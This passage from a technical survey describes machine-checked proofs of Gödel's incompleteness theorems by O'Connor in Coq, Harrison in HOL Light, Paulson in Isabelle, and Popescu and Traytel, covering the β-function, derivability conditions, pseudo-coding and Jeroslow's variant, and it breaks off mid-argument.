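The function checkPrf takes the codes of a formula and a proof. It returns 0 if the proof does not prove the formula, and otherwise returns 1 plus the code of the list of axioms that the proof uses. O'Connor proved that checkPrf is primitive recursive and correct for every pair of numbers.

Because checkPrf returns the list of axioms, the same function works for every theory. O'Connor expresses "x codes a proof in T of the formula with code y" by combining the formula for checkPrf with α, the formula from condition 2, which tests whether each item on the list is an axiom of T. The resulting formula need not express a primitive recursive relation, because T's set of axioms might not be primitive recursive.

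### Storing a sequence in two numbers

O'Connor then proved that every primitive recursive function is representable in NN. For a function f of one argument, this means that some formula F(x, y) satisfies NN ⊢ F(n̄, y) ↔ y = m̄ whenever f(n) = m. The proof is an induction on the way the function is built. Zero, the successor function and composition are straightforward. (Later Coq proofs get past this stage by assuming Church's thesis.)

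Primitive recursion is harder. Suppose that f(0) = c and f(i + 1) = h(i, f(i)). Then f(n) = y if and only if there is a sequence s₀, …, sₙ that starts with c, ends with y, and satisfies sᵢ₊₁ = h(i, sᵢ) at each step. The language of NN can quantify over numbers but not over sequences. Coding the sequence as nested pairs does not solve this by itself, because finding the entry at position i would take another recursion.

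Gödel's β-function finds the entry without recursion. In its usual form, it stores a sequence in two numbers a and b, and the entry at position i is a remainder:

β(a, b, i) = a mod (1 + (i + 1)b)

For example, a = 1521 and b = 6 store the sequence ⟨2, 0, 1⟩. The divisors are 7, 13 and 19:

- 1521 = 217 × 7 + 2, so the entry at position 0 is 2.
- 1521 = 117 × 13 + 0, so the entry at position 1 is 0.
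- 1521 = 80 × 19 + 1, so the entry at position 2 is 1.

The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that this works for every finite sequence. If no two divisors share a prime factor, then for any choice of remainders smaller than the divisors, some number a leaves exactly those remainders. It is therefore enough to choose a b that is divisible by every number from 1 up to the length of the sequence and large enough that each entry is smaller than its divisor.

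To see that no two of these divisors share a prime factor, suppose a prime p divides both 1 + (i + 1)b and 1 + (j + 1)b, where i < j. Then p divides their difference, (j − i)b, so p divides j − i or b. Since j − i is less than the length of the sequence, j − i divides b, so p divides b in either case. But then dividing 1 + (i + 1)b by p leaves remainder 1, which is a contradiction.

O'Connor proved the Chinese remainder theorem in Coq using Olga Caprotti and Martijn Oostdijk's library for proofs about prime numbers.

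### What NN has to prove about β

NN cannot carry out the general argument above, because it has no induction, but the first theorem does not require it to. Coq proves that suitable numbers a and b exist, and NN only has to work with those numbers.

The relation β(a, b, i) = y can be written with addition, multiplication and order alone: y < 1 + (i + 1)b, and for some q ≤ a, a = q(1 + (i + 1)b) + y. For particular numbers, NN has to prove that the right y meets this condition and that no other y does. In the example, at position 0, y must be less than 7. Seven uses of the second axiom for order reduce y < 7̄ to the cases y = 6̄, y = 5̄, …, y = 0̄ and y < 0. The first axiom for order rules out the last case. The same method gives a finite list of possible values for q, and NN proves or refutes each combination by calculation.

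The proof in NN must also treat a and b as variables, because the formula for f(n) = y begins with "there are a and b such that…", and the right value of y has to follow from any a and b that meet the condition. The proof can go through the entries one at a time, since the entry at position 0 is c, the next is h(0, c), and so on up to position n. But this works only if each position holds a single value, and the usual proof that division leaves a unique remainder needs induction, which NN lacks.

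A standard remedy is to define β(a, b, i) as the least y that meets the condition. Two different numbers cannot both be the least, because by the third axiom for order one of them is smaller than the other. NN can prove this for variables a and b without induction.

### From Rosser's sentence to Peano arithmetic

Once substitution is representable, the diagonal lemma follows as in the general proof, and O'Connor used it to obtain Rosser's sentence. *ゲーデルの不完全性定理の形式証明を読む* shows that the code also includes Gödel's original form of the theorem, which assumes ω-consistency.

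O'Connor's PA has no symbol for <, so to apply the theorem to PA, he translated x < y as ∃z (x + Sz = y) and proved that PA proves the translation of every theorem of NN. He also wrote a primitive recursive test for the codes of PA's axioms. Together with the proof in Coq that PA is consistent, these results show, with no remaining hypotheses, that there is a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

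### Harrison's argument from truth

Harrison's semantic argument uses two facts about definability. A formula defines a set of numbers if it is true of exactly the numbers in that set.

1. No formula defines the codes of the true sentences. If True(x) did, the diagonal construction applied to ¬True(x) would give a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true.
2. If some formula defines the axioms of T, then another formula defines the codes of its theorems, because "there is a proof of x from these axioms" is expressible in arithmetic.
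3. The theorems of T and the true sentences are therefore different sets. Either T proves a false sentence, or T fails to prove a true one.
4. If T proves only true sentences, there is a true sentence φ that T does not prove. T does not prove ¬φ either, because ¬φ is false.

This argument still needs codes, the β-function and formulas for substitution and proof checking, but these formulas only have to be true of the right numbers. T does not have to prove anything about them, so the argument applies even to a theory that cannot prove 1 + 1 = 2. The user can establish the formulas' properties in HOL Light with ordinary arithmetic and unrestricted induction, and does not need the work described above on what NN proves about β.

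This proof assumes that T proves only true sentences, which is stronger than assuming that T is consistent. The assumption excludes theories such as PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA), which Rosser's form of the theorem covers.

Harrison also proved a result closer to O'Connor's. According to O'Connor, it establishes the essential incompleteness of Σ1-complete theories, meaning theories that prove every true Σ1 sentence. Assuming Σ1-completeness removes the need to prove separately that each function is representable. If a computation has a certain result, a true Σ1 sentence expresses that fact, and a Σ1-complete theory proves that sentence.

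In 2005, O'Connor noted that Harrison had not yet shown that any particular theory was Σ1-complete. Without such a proof, the HOL Light theorem had no checked example to apply to. Paulson later described Harrison's theorem as being about Peano arithmetic, which suggests that Harrison filled this gap. Σ1-completeness is usually proved by induction on Σ1 formulas. The theory proves true equations between particular numbers by calculation, handles bounded quantifiers by checking each case, and proves existential statements from a particular example. Paulson used a theorem of this kind in his proof to avoid tedious derivations inside the object theory.

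### Why O'Connor's proof does not give the second theorem

O'Connor explains that his proof does not yield the second theorem because he proved the first theorem in Coq, not in PA. From a formal proof of the first theorem in PA, one could mechanically produce a proof in PA that PA proves the first theorem, and the second theorem would follow. A proof in Coq cannot be converted in this way.

For the first theorem, NN verifies facts used in computing the β-function, such as 1521 = 217 × 7 + 2. D2 would also require general laws, for example that any sequence stored by β can be extended by one more entry. O'Connor proved the facts behind such laws in Coq, but D2 would require proofs of them in PA.

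O'Connor proposed to continue by proving the three derivability conditions for PA, and expected D3 to be the hardest. He had prepared for this by writing the formulas for primitive recursive functions so that all their unbounded quantifiers are existential, which makes them Σ1. He did not prove in Coq that they are Σ1, because the first theorem does not require it. He expected D3 to follow easily once he had shown that PA proves σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ.

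Saitou and Noguchi write that O'Connor's implementation "assumes several facts needed for the proof of G2 as axioms", where G2 is the second theorem. They do not name the facts in that passage, and the remark does not match the proof O'Connor published in 2005. His paper treats the second theorem as future work. The only added axiom it mentions comes from a Coq library for sets, and O'Connor says he never used that axiom. The description of his public repository mentions only the first theorem, and so does the page for the packaged version, Rocq's *coq-goedel* (2021).

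The most likely candidates are D2 and D3, perhaps in supplementary files or in O'Connor's 2009 doctoral thesis, which Saitou and Noguchi also cite. A proof of the second theorem that assumed D2 and D3 would be only conditional.

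## Paulson's proof of the second theorem in Isabelle

Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who first designed Isabelle, completed machine-checked proofs of both incompleteness theorems in 2013. His proof of the second theorem was the first to be machine-checked, and it required him to establish D2 and D3, which Shankar and O'Connor had not needed. Avigad (2013) passed on Paulson's announcement to researchers that June in *incompleteness theorems formally verified*. Paulson (2014) wrote *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* for logicians and concentrated on steps that published proofs explain badly. His 2015 paper on Nominal Isabelle describes the machine proof itself.

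The project began when a logician suggested that nobody had ever proved the second theorem rigorously. Paulson came to sympathize with this view because he found substantial gaps in most published proofs. He followed a 2003 monograph by Stanisław Świerczkowski, which proves both theorems for hereditarily finite sets in far more detail than most textbooks.

### Sets in place of numbers

The object theory is HF, whose three axioms appeared above with Shankar's proof. Its only constant is 0, the empty set, and its only function symbol is ⊳, which adds a member to a set. Other familiar facts of set theory must be proved from the axioms. For example, proving that two sets with the same members are equal takes an induction.

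An ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ is the set {{x}, {x, y}}, and a sequence is a set of pairs, each giving a position and its entry. Paulson's codes are nested pairs. The constant 0 has code 0, and the variables x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on have codes 1, 2, 3 and so on. The code of each remaining symbol is a tuple of zeros, with two for ∈, three for ⊳, four for = and so on up to seven for ∃. For example, the formula x₀ ∈ x₁ has the code ⟨⟨0, 0⟩, 1, 2⟩.

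Adding an entry to a sequence, for example, takes less work in HF than in arithmetic. In arithmetic, Gödel's β-function encodes a sequence as two numbers, and a longer sequence needs two new numbers that give the same remainders as before, plus one for the new entry. To prove in PA that such numbers always exist, one has to prove a form of the Chinese remainder theorem, along with facts about divisibility and common multiples. In HF, if s has n entries at positions 0 to n − 1, then s ⊳ ⟨n, v⟩ is the same sequence with v added at the end.

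Joining two sequences takes a little more work, because the positions in the second have to shift by the length of the first. The proof of the second theorem therefore needs some laws of addition. The proof of the first does not need addition, and neither proof needs multiplication.

Paulson doubts that {{x}, {x, y}} is a more natural way to represent a pair than 2^x · 3^y. He uses sets because they save work inside the object theory. A proof in HF has none of Isabelle's conveniences, such as automatic simplification or recursive definitions. Even the elementary properties of the subset relation took over 200 lines to prove.

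### HF and Peano arithmetic

Gödel's theorems are usually stated for theories of arithmetic, so one might object that a theorem about HF is a different result. The answer is that HF and PA can each interpret the other. Paulson, in slides also titled *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, gives the function that turns sets into numbers:

f(x) = the sum of 2^f(y) over all members y of x

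The empty set becomes 0, {0} becomes 2⁰ = 1, and {0, {0}} becomes 2⁰ + 2¹ = 3. A set x is a member of y exactly when the binary expansion of f(y) has a 1 in position f(x), counting from 0 on the right. PA can express this relation and prove the translated axioms of HF. Conversely, the sets 0, {0}, {0, {0}}, … can serve as the natural numbers in HF, which can then prove the translated axioms of PA.

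Świerczkowski states a stronger result, that HF and PA are definitionally equivalent. This means that translating a sentence from one theory to the other and back gives an equivalent sentence, so an undecidable sentence of HF translates into an undecidable sentence of PA.

The second theorem takes one more step. If PA proved Con(PA), then HF would prove the translation of Con(PA). To conclude that HF proves Con(HF), HF must also prove that any contradiction in HF would yield a contradiction in PA. Logicians regard this proof as routine, since the translation works line by line. But the chapters of the proof document *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Paulson and Bailitis, 2026) do not include it, so the machine-checked theorem is about HF only. The objection is right about what Isabelle has checked, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem for PA.

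### Names for formulas, indices for codes

Paulson represents bound variables in two ways. For the formulas the Isabelle user sees, he uses Christian Urban's nominal package, which supports ordinary variable names but ignores the choice of bound names. The formulas ∃x∃y (x ∈ y) and ∃v∃w (v ∈ w) are therefore the same object, just as {0, 1} and {1, 0} are the same set.

This makes substitution easier to handle. To substitute a term t for x in ∃y A, Paulson's definition substitutes t for x in A, provided that y differs from x and does not occur in t. The definition needs no other case, because the package can always choose a bound name that meets this condition. In an induction on formulas, the user can assume that bound names never clash with other names. Paulson proves in two steps that two substitutions can take place in either order, a lemma that was part of O'Connor's 1,900-line induction.

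The user must prove that every function on formulas treats names properly, which occasionally takes subtle reasoning. Long definitions also need many conditions to keep their variables distinct. One operation on codes uses 12 bound variables. Isabelle took tens of seconds to process definitions of this kind.

Nominal syntax would not work for codes. It treats a formula as the class of all its renamings, which is an infinite set, and HF has no infinite sets. HF would also have to develop the theory of the nominal package. Paulson therefore uses de Bruijn indices in codes. Index 0 refers to the innermost enclosing quantifier, index 1 to the next one out, and so on. The formula ∃x∃y (x ∈ y) takes this form in three steps:

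1. Start with x ∈ y, where both variables are free.
2. Replace y by index 0 and add a quantifier, which gives ∃(x ∈ 0).
3. Replace x by index 1, because there is now a quantifier in between, and add another quantifier. The result is ∃∃(1 ∈ 0).

The 0 and 1 here are indices, not sets. Bound variables no longer have names, so substitution cannot capture a variable. Such formulas are hard to read. Paulson had found this a severe obstacle in an earlier project on set theory, but it does not matter for codes, because nobody needs to read them.

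A function translates ordinary formulas into de Bruijn form. It keeps a list of the variables bound so far, innermost first, and replaces each bound variable with its position in the list. It leaves free variables unchanged. Paulson proved that every well-formed de Bruijn formula is the translation of an ordinary formula, and that the coded version of substitution agrees with substitution on ordinary formulas.

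### What HF has to prove itself

HF cannot define functions by recursion, so Paulson describes each computation by a sequence. For example, t codes a constant term (a term without variables) if some sequence ends in t and each of its entries is either 0 or the code of u ⊳ v, for some u and v whose codes occur earlier in the sequence. He defines substitution, formulas and proofs similarly.

Paulson wrote most of these definitions twice, once as a formula of HF and once as a "shadow" in Isabelle's own logic. He could then prove facts about the shadow with Isabelle's full resources and transfer many of them to HF by the theorem that HF proves every true Σ sentence. Here a Σ formula is one equivalent to a formula built from atomic formulas with "and", "or", ∃ and bounded quantifiers of the form ∀x ∈ y. He wrote almost all his definitions as Σ formulas so that this theorem would apply.

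It applies only to particular cases. For example, it shows that HF proves the correct result of substituting a given term into a given formula, but not that HF proves a general law, such as that the result of any substitution is unique. Paulson needed this law for the diagonal lemma and had to prove it inside HF, in a proof of nearly 500 lines.

D2 needs more laws of this sort, about joining coded proofs, and D3 also needs general laws about substitution. For example, one can substitute into the code of t ⊳ u by substituting into the codes of t and u and combining the results. The proof of this law takes nearly 150 lines, because it has to join the sequences for the two smaller substitutions in HF and check the result. Paulson needed over 2,800 lines for these laws and the underlying facts about sequences.

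Part of this resulted from Paulson's choice to let the set representing a sequence contain entries beyond its stated end, which made the first theorem easier to prove. For the second theorem, he had to cut off the extra entries within HF before joining two sequences. Świerczkowski's stricter definition would have avoided this step.

### Why D3 needs formulas with free variables

Paulson proved D3 in the usual way, by showing that HF proves σ → □σ for every Σ sentence σ. The natural approach is induction on the structure of σ.

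This approach fails at the first quantifier. The sentence ∃x α(x) is built from α(x), which has a free variable, so an induction hypothesis about sentences does not apply to α(x). Nor can one simply allow free variables in the statement. Write Pf(z) for the provability predicate with a variable z, so that □φ is Pf(⌜φ⌝), and consider

x ∈ y → Pf(⌜x ∈ y⌝).

HF cannot prove this implication. The code ⌜x ∈ y⌝ is a fixed set in which the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the letters x and y, whatever the values of x and y. If HF proved the implication, then by substituting 0 for x and {0} for y, it would also prove Pf(⌜x ∈ y⌝). This formula means that x ∈ y has a proof with its variables left free, and hence that HF proves that every set is a member of every set.

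The required statement is that if x ∈ y, then HF proves t ∈ u, where t and u are constant terms naming the values of x and y. The code inside Pf therefore has to vary with x and y.

Świerczkowski's "pseudo-coding" makes this possible by leaving chosen variables in place when coding a formula. The ordinary code of x ∈ y is ⟨⟨0, 0⟩, 1, 2⟩, while its pseudo-code is ⟨⟨0, 0⟩, x, y⟩. Paulson also renames the variables and writes ⌊x′ ∈ y′⌋ for ⟨⟨0, 0⟩, x′, y′⟩, where x′ and y′ stand for codes of terms that name x and y. For example, if x is 0 and y is {0}, then x′ can be 0, the code of the term 0, and y′ can be ⟨⟨0, 0, 0⟩, 0, 0⟩, the code of the term 0 ⊳ 0. With these values, ⌊x′ ∈ y′⌋ is the code of the sentence 0 ∈ 0 ⊳ 0, which HF proves.

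### Naming a set

The proof must still connect x′ with x. In arithmetic this is easy because each number has exactly one numeral, so a function can map the number to that numeral's code. In HF, however, sets have no standard names. If we write 1 for 0 ⊳ 0, the set {0, 1} has the names (0 ⊳ 0) ⊳ 1 and (0 ⊳ 1) ⊳ 0, and inserting a member again gives further names.

A function would have to assign one name to each set, for instance by inserting the members in a fixed order. Świerczkowski tried to define such an order on all hereditarily finite sets, but Paulson found this account incomplete and difficult to carry out inside HF. Comparing sets by their numbers f(x) would also work, but it too would take considerable effort.

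Paulson found that HF does not need a function. He used a relation QR(x, x′), which holds when x′ is the code of some constant term that names x. Two rules generate it:

- QR(0, 0).
- If QR(x, x′) and QR(y, y′), then QR(x ⊳ y, ⟨⌜⊳⌝, x′, y′⟩).

HF proves by induction that every x has at least one such x′. It does not have to prove that there is only one.

The statement for the induction is now as follows. If α is a Σ formula with free variables x and y, then HF proves

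QR(x, x′), QR(y, y′) ⊢ α(x, y) → Pf(⌊α(x′, y′)⌋),

where the formulas to the left of ⊢ are assumptions. With more free variables, there are more assumptions of the same kind. If α has no free variables, there are no assumptions, and the statement becomes α → □α.

### Moving a theorem inside the provability predicate

Each case of the induction uses a transfer rule: if HF proves β(x, y), then under the assumptions QR(x, x′) and QR(y, y′), HF also proves Pf(⌊β(x′, y′)⌋). Paulson illustrates it with the theorem y ∈ x ⊳ y:

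1. ⊢ Pf(⌜y ∈ x ⊳ y⌝), by D1.
2. QR(x, x′) ⊢ Pf(⟨⌜∈⌝, ⌜y⌝, ⟨⌜⊳⌝, x′, ⌜y⌝⟩⟩), replacing the code of the variable x by x′.
3. QR(x, x′), QR(y, y′) ⊢ Pf(⟨⌜∈⌝, y′, ⟨⌜⊳⌝, x′, y′⟩⟩), replacing the code of the variable y by y′.

In step 3, the variable x′ could stand for any set, including the code of y, in which case replacing the code of y would also change x′. The assumption QR(x, x′) excludes this, because HF can prove from it that x′ is the code of a constant term, which substitution leaves unchanged.

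These replacements rely on a rule that allows any term to replace a free variable in a theorem. Paulson's version of the HF calculus does not have this rule, but its effect can be derived from the other rules. He judged it infeasible to repeat that derivation inside Pf, so he added the rule to the definition of Pf. The consistency statement in his theorem is therefore about a calculus with one extra rule. As Feferman's predicate showed, the second theorem can fail even for a predicate that is true of exactly the provable sentences. But the extra rule is an ordinary one that Świerczkowski's calculus also contains, and Paulson proved D2 and D3 for the extended predicate itself.

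### The case x ∈ y

The base case of the induction is

QR(x, x′), QR(y, y′) ⊢ x ∈ y → Pf(⌊x′ ∈ y′⌋).

The obvious approach is to look at how y′ is built. If y is 0, then x ∈ y is false and there is nothing to prove. If y is y₁ ⊳ y₂, then x ∈ y means that x ∈ y₁ or x = y₂. The first alternative is an instance of the same claim with the simpler set y₁. The second requires a proof that HF can prove the two names equal:

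x = y₂ → Pf(⌊x′ = y₂′⌋).

In arithmetic, equal numbers have the same numeral, so the only equations to prove are trivial ones between identical terms. In HF, x′ and y₂′ may be codes of different terms for the same set, such as (0 ⊳ 0) ⊳ 1 and (0 ⊳ 1) ⊳ 0. HF can prove that these two terms are equal, but D3 requires HF to prove that it can prove every such equation.

Two sets are equal if each is a subset of the other, so Paulson proved the claim for ∈ together with a matching claim for ⊆:

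(x ∈ y → Pf(⌊x′ ∈ y′⌋)) ∧ (x ⊆ y → Pf(⌊x′ ⊆ y′⌋))

For ⊆, the argument looks at how x′ is built. If x is 0, then x ⊆ y always holds, and the transfer rule turns the theorem 0 ⊆ y into what is needed. If x is x₁ ⊳ x₂, the argument has four steps:

1. From x₁ ⊳ x₂ ⊆ y, HF infers x₁ ⊆ y and x₂ ∈ y.
2. The induction hypothesis gives Pf(⌊x₁′ ⊆ y′⌋) and Pf(⌊x₂′ ∈ y′⌋).
3. HF proves x₁ ⊆ y → (x₂ ∈ y → x₁ ⊳ x₂ ⊆ y), and the transfer rule puts this theorem inside Pf.
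4. Two uses of D2 give Pf(⌊x₁′ ⊳ x₂′ ⊆ y′⌋).

The case x = y₂ also follows, because the induction hypothesis covers both x ⊆ y₂ and y₂ ⊆ x. The claims for ∈ and ⊆ use each other, so the induction must be on a quantity that decreases in both proofs. Paulson used the sum of the lengths of the sequences that build x′ and y′, and every step above replaces x or y by something with a shorter sequence.

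Paulson had to carry out this whole induction inside HF. The main proof is nearly 340 lines long, and its induction formula begins with eight universal quantifiers that must be instantiated each time the induction hypothesis is used. He had already used the same argument in Isabelle's own logic to show that t ∈ u is a Σ formula for all terms t and u. He was not surprised to need it again, since in principle one can prove the second theorem by carrying out the proof of the first inside the object theory.

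### Connectives and quantifiers

For α ∧ β, the induction hypotheses give Pf(⌊α⌋) and Pf(⌊β⌋). HF proves α → (β → α ∧ β), so the transfer rule and two uses of D2 give Pf(⌊α ∧ β⌋). Disjunction is similar.

For ∃x α(x), suppose x satisfies α. HF proves that x has a name with some code x′, so the induction hypothesis gives Pf(⌊α(x′)⌋). Since HF also proves α(x) → ∃x α(x), transfer and D2 give Pf(⌊∃x α(x)⌋). This step failed when the induction was restricted to sentences.

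Bounded universal quantification has a reputation as the delicate case. Suppose that ∀i ∈ j α(i) holds, and let j′ code a name for j. The aim is Pf(⌊∀i ∈ j′ α(i)⌋). The induction hypothesis provides a separate proof of α(i) for each member i of j, and HF must combine these into a single proof of the quantified formula. A second induction, on the length of the sequence that builds j′, achieves this:

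1. If j is 0, HF proves ∀i ∈ 0 α(i), because 0 has no members, and the transfer rule applies.
2. If j is j₁ ⊳ j₂, then α holds of every member of j₁ and of j₂ itself. The second induction gives Pf(⌊∀i ∈ j₁′ α(i)⌋), since j₁′ has a shorter sequence than j′.
3. The main induction hypothesis, applied to j₂, gives Pf(⌊α(j₂′)⌋).
4. HF proves that if α holds of every member of j₁ and of j₂, it holds of every member of j₁ ⊳ j₂. Transfer and D2 complete the step.

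This works only if j does not occur free in α. Otherwise, passing from j to j₁ would change both the property α and the set whose elements must satisfy it. Paulson therefore did the main induction on "strict" Σ formulas, which exclude such cases and contain no terms other than variables. Every other bounded quantification reduces to this form, because ∀i ∈ t α(i) is equivalent to ∃y (y = t ∧ ∀i ∈ y α(i)) for a new variable y. Świerczkowski did not impose the condition on j and needed an extra case in his proof.

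Much of the remaining difficulty in Isabelle came from keeping track of names, because each quantifier adds a new pair of variables such as i and i′. The completed induction shows that HF proves σ → □σ for every Σ sentence σ, and D3 is the case where σ is □φ.

Paulson then derived the second theorem directly from Gödel's sentence G. D3 gives □G → □□G. Since HF proves G → ¬□G, D1 and D2 give □G → □¬□G. Together these imply □G → □⊥. If HF proved Con(HF), it would therefore prove ¬□G and hence G, which the first theorem rules out. (Janis Bailitis added Löb's theorem to the development in 2025.)

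### Errors in the published proofs

Some of the mistakes Paulson found in Świerczkowski's monograph were small. One axiom for "or" contained "and", which Świerczkowski had defined in terms of "or", so the axiom was unlikely to work. Paulson replaced it with nested implications. Świerczkowski defined a Σ formula as one that HF proves equivalent to a strict Σ formula, but omitted the necessary condition that the strict formula has no additional free variables. He also did not clearly state that t ∈ u and t = u are Σ formulas for all terms, which is far from obvious.

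The missing order on sets was a real gap, but the theorem still holds. The proof needs only that HF can prove equations between different names for the same set, and the joint induction on ∈ and ⊆ shows this without an order.

Notation caused the most trouble. Authors often write Q(x) for the code of a name for x, as if Q were a function symbol. HF has no such symbol, so a formula containing Q(x) has to be an abbreviation. Świerczkowski and George Boolos, in his 1993 book *The Logic of Provability*, both say that A(Q(x)) stands for ∃x′ (QR(x, x′) ∧ A(x′)). Paulson first tried to expand Q in this way inside the coded formula. But x then remains free in the code, and its value could be the code of the variable y, so a later substitution for y could change it. He solved this by putting QR(x, x′) among the assumptions, outside the code.

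Paulson also says that Boolos is "quite wrong" to claim that the transformed formula has the same free variables as the original. This criticism goes too far if the abbreviation is expanded outside Pf. The resulting formula, ∃x′ (QR(x, x′) ∧ Pf(⌊α(x′)⌋)), has x free, and HF can derive it from Paulson's version because every x has some x′. The notation is misleading, but the underlying argument is correct.

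Paulson spent weeks on failed attempts before he understood Świerczkowski's phrase "constant term", which in the relevant passage refers to a term, possibly a variable such as x′, whose value is the code of a constant term. The project took about a year alongside his other duties, including four months on the second theorem after the first was complete. His first complete version contained thousands of lines from abandoned attempts.

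### The assumption of soundness

Paulson's theorems cover HF and any theory that adds to it one axiom that is true of the hereditarily finite sets. Several axioms can be joined into one with "and", so the theorems also apply when finitely many true axioms are added. O'Connor's version of the first theorem allowed infinitely many added axioms and did not require them to be true.

Because the extra axiom must be true, the first theorem assumes more than consistency. In the 2015 paper, Paulson states only the hypothesis that the theory is consistent, and he counts this as an improvement on Gödel's ω-consistency. But his proof also uses the step from "the theory T proves □φ" to "T proves φ". He justifies this step by soundness. Every theorem of T is true, so □φ is true, and φ therefore has a proof. Consistency alone would not justify the step, because HF with the axiom ¬Con(HF) is a counterexample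 of the same kind as PA with ¬Con(PA).

The second theorem's consistency hypothesis was redundant, because Isabelle can prove that a theory with only true axioms is consistent. The current proof file, *Theory Goedel_II*, states the theorem without it.

The second theorem does not require the restriction to true axioms. Its proof needs T not to prove G, which follows from consistency and D1, but it does not depend on whether T refutes G. Popescu and Traytel (2026), in *From Abstract to Concrete Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, reworked Paulson's development to remove the restriction, so their version covers every consistent extension of HF by finitely many axioms.

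## Popescu and Traytel's list of sufficient conditions

Shankar, O'Connor, Harrison and Paulson each proved incompleteness for theories in one fixed language, either of arithmetic or of sets. In *A Formally Verified Abstract Account of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2019), Popescu and Traytel left the language and the axioms largely unspecified and used Isabelle to work out what each version of the theorems requires of them. Their longer journal article, *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant* (2021), extends the results.

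Isabelle lets a user declare a context, which is a list of unspecified objects with assumptions about them, and prove theorems inside it. The theorems then hold for any logic that meets the assumptions. Popescu and Traytel declared 65 such contexts, so that each theorem could draw on only the assumptions it needs. (Saitou and Noguchi's Lean development has an abstract layer of its own for provability predicates.)

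### What the framework assumes

The assumptions come in six layers:

1. Syntax. There are variables, terms and formulas, with operations for free variables and substitution. The framework does not define substitution. It only requires certain laws, such as that substituting for a variable that is not free in φ leaves φ unchanged.
2. Provability. The provable formulas are closed under the rules of intuitionistic logic, which is constructive like Coq's. Classical theories also qualify. Some versions need a relation "p is a proof of φ" as well.
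3. Arithmetic. Some terms without variables count as numerals. Rosser's version also needs an order on them.
4. Codes. Every formula and proof has a numeral as its code, and the theory represents certain operations on codes.
5. Derivability conditions. These are D1, D2, D3 and some variants.
6. A standard model. This optional layer adds a notion of truth.

None of the layers mentions addition, multiplication or induction. A concrete theory may need all three to meet the conditions, but the abstract proofs never use them directly.

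The syntax layer took more work than its short description suggests. The proofs often replace several variables at once, and replacing them one at a time can give the wrong answer. For example, swapping x and y in x < y should give y < x, but replacing x by y gives y < y, and then replacing y by x gives x < x. Popescu and Traytel first replaced the old variables by fresh ones, then put in the new terms, and proved that the choice of fresh variables makes no difference. Any logic with a well-behaved substitution for single variables can now use this result.

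The provability layer has two theories, a basic theory B, such as Q, and an extension T, such as PA. Representation takes place in B, and the incompleteness theorem is about T.

### The requirements of each version

In the table, self-substitution takes a formula φ(x) to φ(⌜φ⌝), and G and R are the Gödel and Rosser sentences. In Jeroslow's version, the function neg takes the code of a formula to the code of its negation.

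| Version | T must be | Operations and relations to represent | Other requirements | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's first theorem | ω-consistent | self-substitution; "p is a proof of φ", cleanly | none | T neither proves nor refutes G |
| Rosser's first theorem | consistent | the same, and negation | an order with two properties | T neither proves nor refutes R |
| Semantic first theorem | ω-consistent | the same as for Gödel's | B proves only true sentences; truth obeys basic laws for → and ∀ | G is also true |
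| Standard second theorem | consistent | self-substitution | D1, D2, D3 | T does not prove ¬□⊥ |
| Jeroslow's second theorem, as corrected | consistent | neg, and the function behind his fixed point | D1; a stronger D3; function terms or a weak form of D2 | T does not prove that no formula is provable together with its negation |

"Cleanly" means that T must refute "n codes a proof of G" even when n codes no proof, a requirement that, according to Popescu and Traytel, the literature does not state explicitly. To apply ω-consistency, one has to show that T refutes the claim for every number n. Ordinary representability guarantees this only when n codes some proof, and in most numbering schemes many numbers code none.

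Rosser's version weakens the assumption of ω-consistency to consistency, but it needs an order ≺ with two properties. First, if B proves φ(m) for every numeral m, then for each numeral n, T must prove that φ holds of everything below n. Second, for each numeral n, T must prove that everything is either above n or equal to one of finitely many numerals. Q has such an order, so Rosser's version is a clear improvement for arithmetic. Only Gödel's version applies to a logic without one. Rosser's version also gains nothing when T proves only true sentences, because T is then ω-consistent anyway.

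Separating B from T helps in the semantic version because only B has to be sound, so T may prove false sentences. Rosser's version also has a semantic form. When T is PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA) and B is Q, it shows that T's undecidable Rosser sentence is true. The separation does not make the second theorem more general.

Popescu and Traytel compared the earlier machine-checked proofs with their list. Shankar's undecidable sentence is essentially the negation of a Rosser sentence, and the abstract proof needs only small changes to cover it. They also report that Harrison proved Q to be Σ1-complete, so his theorem has concrete instances. Harrison's theorem assumes only Σ1-soundness. The abstract version assumes ω-consistency instead, because the framework does not distinguish Σ1 formulas from others.

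### Jeroslow's argument for doing without D2

In 1973, Robert Jeroslow argued that the second theorem does not need D2. His sentence J is equivalent to the provability of its own negation, whereas Gödel's G is equivalent to its own unprovability:

T ⊢ J ↔ □¬J.

The argument needs T ⊢ J → □J. With an ordinary diagonal sentence, D3 gives only □¬J → □□¬J. Getting from □□¬J to □J requires applying D2 to the implication □¬J → J.

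Jeroslow avoided this step by making J itself a statement that something is provable. As before, Pf(z) is the provability predicate with a variable z. J is the sentence Pf(neg(τ)), where τ is a term such that T ⊢ τ = ⌜J⌝.

To construct τ, suppose that the language has a symbol for every computable function the argument uses. Let f be the function that takes the code of a function symbol g and returns the code of the sentence Pf(neg(g(⌜g⌝))). Let τ be the term f(⌜f⌝). By the definition of f, the value of τ is the code of Pf(neg(f(⌜f⌝))). This sentence is Pf(neg(τ)), which is J, and T can prove that τ has this value.

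Jeroslow also strengthened D3, so that T ⊢ Pf(t) → Pf(⌜Pf(t)⌝) for every term t without variables, not just for codes of sentences. The proof then has six steps:

1. T ⊢ J ↔ □¬J, because T proves τ = ⌜J⌝ and neg(⌜J⌝) = ⌜¬J⌝.
2. T ⊢ J → □J, by the stronger D3 with neg(τ) as t.
3. T ⊢ J → (□J ∧ □¬J), by lines 1 and 2.
4. Suppose T proves that no formula is provable together with its negation. Then T ⊢ ¬J.
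5. T ⊢ □¬J, by D1.
6. T ⊢ J, by lines 1 and 5, so T is inconsistent.

### The gap in the argument

The usual language of arithmetic has no symbols for f or neg. Jeroslow used "pseudo-terms" instead, which are formulas that T proves to have exactly one value for each input. Suppose N(y, z) expresses that z is neg(y), and F(y) expresses that y is the value of τ. There are then two ways to write out Pf(neg(τ)):

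- J: ∃y (F(y) ∧ ∃z (N(y, z) ∧ Pf(z)))
- J′: ∃z (∃y (F(y) ∧ N(y, z)) ∧ Pf(z))

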